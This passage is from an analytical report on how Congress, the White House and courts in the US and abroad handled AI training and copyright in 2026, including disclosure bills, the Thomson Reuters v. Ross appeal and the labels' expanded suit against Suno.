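Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced the CLEAR Act on 10 February, 19 days after the launch. The bill covers disclosure of the copyrighted works used to train publicly released models. Songwriters of North America, a founding member of the coalition, applauded it in a statement published by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), and the Copyright Alliance (2026) said there was "an urgent need for transparency". The bill would give copyright owners information but would not settle whether developers must pay them.

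The campaign almost certainly didn't lead to Schiff's disclosure bill, even though the bill came less than three weeks after the launch. Schiff had proposed a similar rule in 2024, when he was in the House of Representatives, and senators rarely write a bill and find a cosponsor from the other party that quickly.

The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena training records. Madeleine Dean sponsored the House version and also sponsors the NO FAKES Act there. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the TRAIN Act as introduced.

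Marsha Blackburn went further on 18 March with a draft of a much larger bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* quotes James Silverberg, head of ASCRL, a society that collects license money for illustrators and photographers. He praised the draft for affirming that creators must control how AI systems use their works. The proposal came much closer than either disclosure bill to what the January 2026 campaign had asked for, but it was only a discussion draft.

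Two days later the White House published its own framework for a national AI law. According to the Recording Academy's *White House Proposes New National Framework for AI*, the framework repeated the administration's view that training on copyrighted works is fair use. It also acknowledged that others disagreed and recommended leaving the question to the courts. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the administration told Congress not to interfere with the courts' decision.

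The Recording Academy called this a concession to creators, since a judge might still rule for them. The Copyright Alliance (2026) was also pleased, and said the framework reflected its own "long held views". The framework was better for the coalition than the exemption for AI training it had warned about in January.

If Congress follows the White House's recommendation to leave the question to the courts, it will neither declare training to be fair use nor require licenses. Copyright owners are not guaranteed to win in court, since the first two US rulings on generative AI favored the developers. Blackburn's draft, which addresses training directly, fits the recommendation less well than a disclosure rule does.

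The January 2026 campaign may have influenced the White House framework, which appeared two months after the launch and rejected the kind of exemption the organizers had warned about. No public document connects the two, though, and the Copyright Alliance and many other groups had been asking the government to leave fair use to the courts since long before the campaign. It is also unclear whether anyone in the administration had planned to ask Congress for an exemption.

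Congress also held two hearings at which lawmakers discussed AI and copyright. Shira Perlmutter, whom the administration had tried to remove in 2025, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 12 May. *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (Perlmutter, 2026) still gave her title as Register of Copyrights. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the senators asked mostly about AI and Cox v. Sony, a recent Supreme Court decision on when an internet provider is liable for its customers' piracy. On 30 June, a House subcommittee held a hearing on protecting creators, where Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, gave an opening statement (Raskin, 2026, *Ranking Member Raskin’s Opening Statement at Subcommittee Hearing on Protecting Creators*). Neither hearing is known to have moved a bill on AI training closer to a vote.

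### The courts

The most important American ruling on AI training in 2026 came on 29 September from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. The court held that it was not fair use for Ross Intelligence to copy case summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a competing search tool.

Copyright owners now had an appeals court decision against a company that had trained AI on their work without permission, but the decision is narrow. Ross's tool found existing court decisions in response to a user's question, whereas a chatbot or music generator produces new text or sound. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI for that reason, so OpenAI or Suno can argue that the ruling does not apply to them. It also binds lower federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Hollich's summary, "Training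 is not fair use", is accurate for Ross but too broad as a general rule.

The January 2026 campaign had no visible effect on this outcome. Thomson Reuters had sued Ross in 2020, and the screenwriters' and actors' unions filed their brief supporting Thomson Reuters two months before the campaign launched.

#### A much larger case against Suno

The original lawsuit that Universal, Sony and Warner brought against Suno listed only 560 recordings. Universal and Sony said they later learned from Suno's records that it had used "millions", and in May they asked to add 61,026 works, according to a court filing that the American Federation of Musicians quotes. The judge told them to bring a separate case instead. They sued again on 18 September, over 60,202 recordings, as reported in PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

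Courts award these damages per work, so the additional recordings increase the amount Suno could owe. At the rates Anthropic had faced for its pirated books, 60,202 recordings could cost Suno between about $45 million and $9 billion, compared with at most $84 million for the original 560. The total could be lower if the court treats an album as a single work, and Suno would owe nothing if it won on fair use. But a small company may prefer to settle rather than take that risk.

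A settlement would probably include a license, as earlier settlements did. The AFM has prepared for this by stating in its complaint that any future deal between Universal and Suno would also fall under the union's contract.

Independent musicians were trying to recover money without the major labels. In July, *Class Action Lawyers Fight for Indie Artists Exploited by Generative AI Training* (Boisvert, 2026) reported on new class actions on their behalf against AI companies. These cases partly address Hogg and Garcia's worry that only large copyright owners can make developers pay. But a class action usually produces a single payment for past copying and gives the musicians no continuing income or say in future deals.

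#### Courts abroad

Foreign courts have reached different answers, which matters to a coalition with members in 34 countries. According to Hollich, the outcome of ANI Media v. OpenAI in India was that training is fair dealing, a doctrine similar to fair use, and the outcome of Like Company v. Google in the European Union was that the text and data mining exception allows training, but a system's output may still infringe.

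Two rulings from November 2025 show how much liability can depend on whether a model contains copies. A British court found that Stable Diffusion does not infringe, because it does not store the works it learned from. A German court held that OpenAI had infringed the rights in song lyrics both by storing them in its model and by reproducing them for users. The cases involved different systems and different evidence about what each had memorized, but a developer that operates in both countries would have to satisfy both courts.

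#### The cases against OpenAI

The combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in New York in November 2026. They are especially important to the coalition because they include the Authors Guild's class action and newspapers' claims, and because they concern general chatbots, which the Third Circuit did not consider. A fair use decision there could affect far more coalition members than the Ross ruling did, though it would bind only the parties at first and the losing side would almost certainly appeal.
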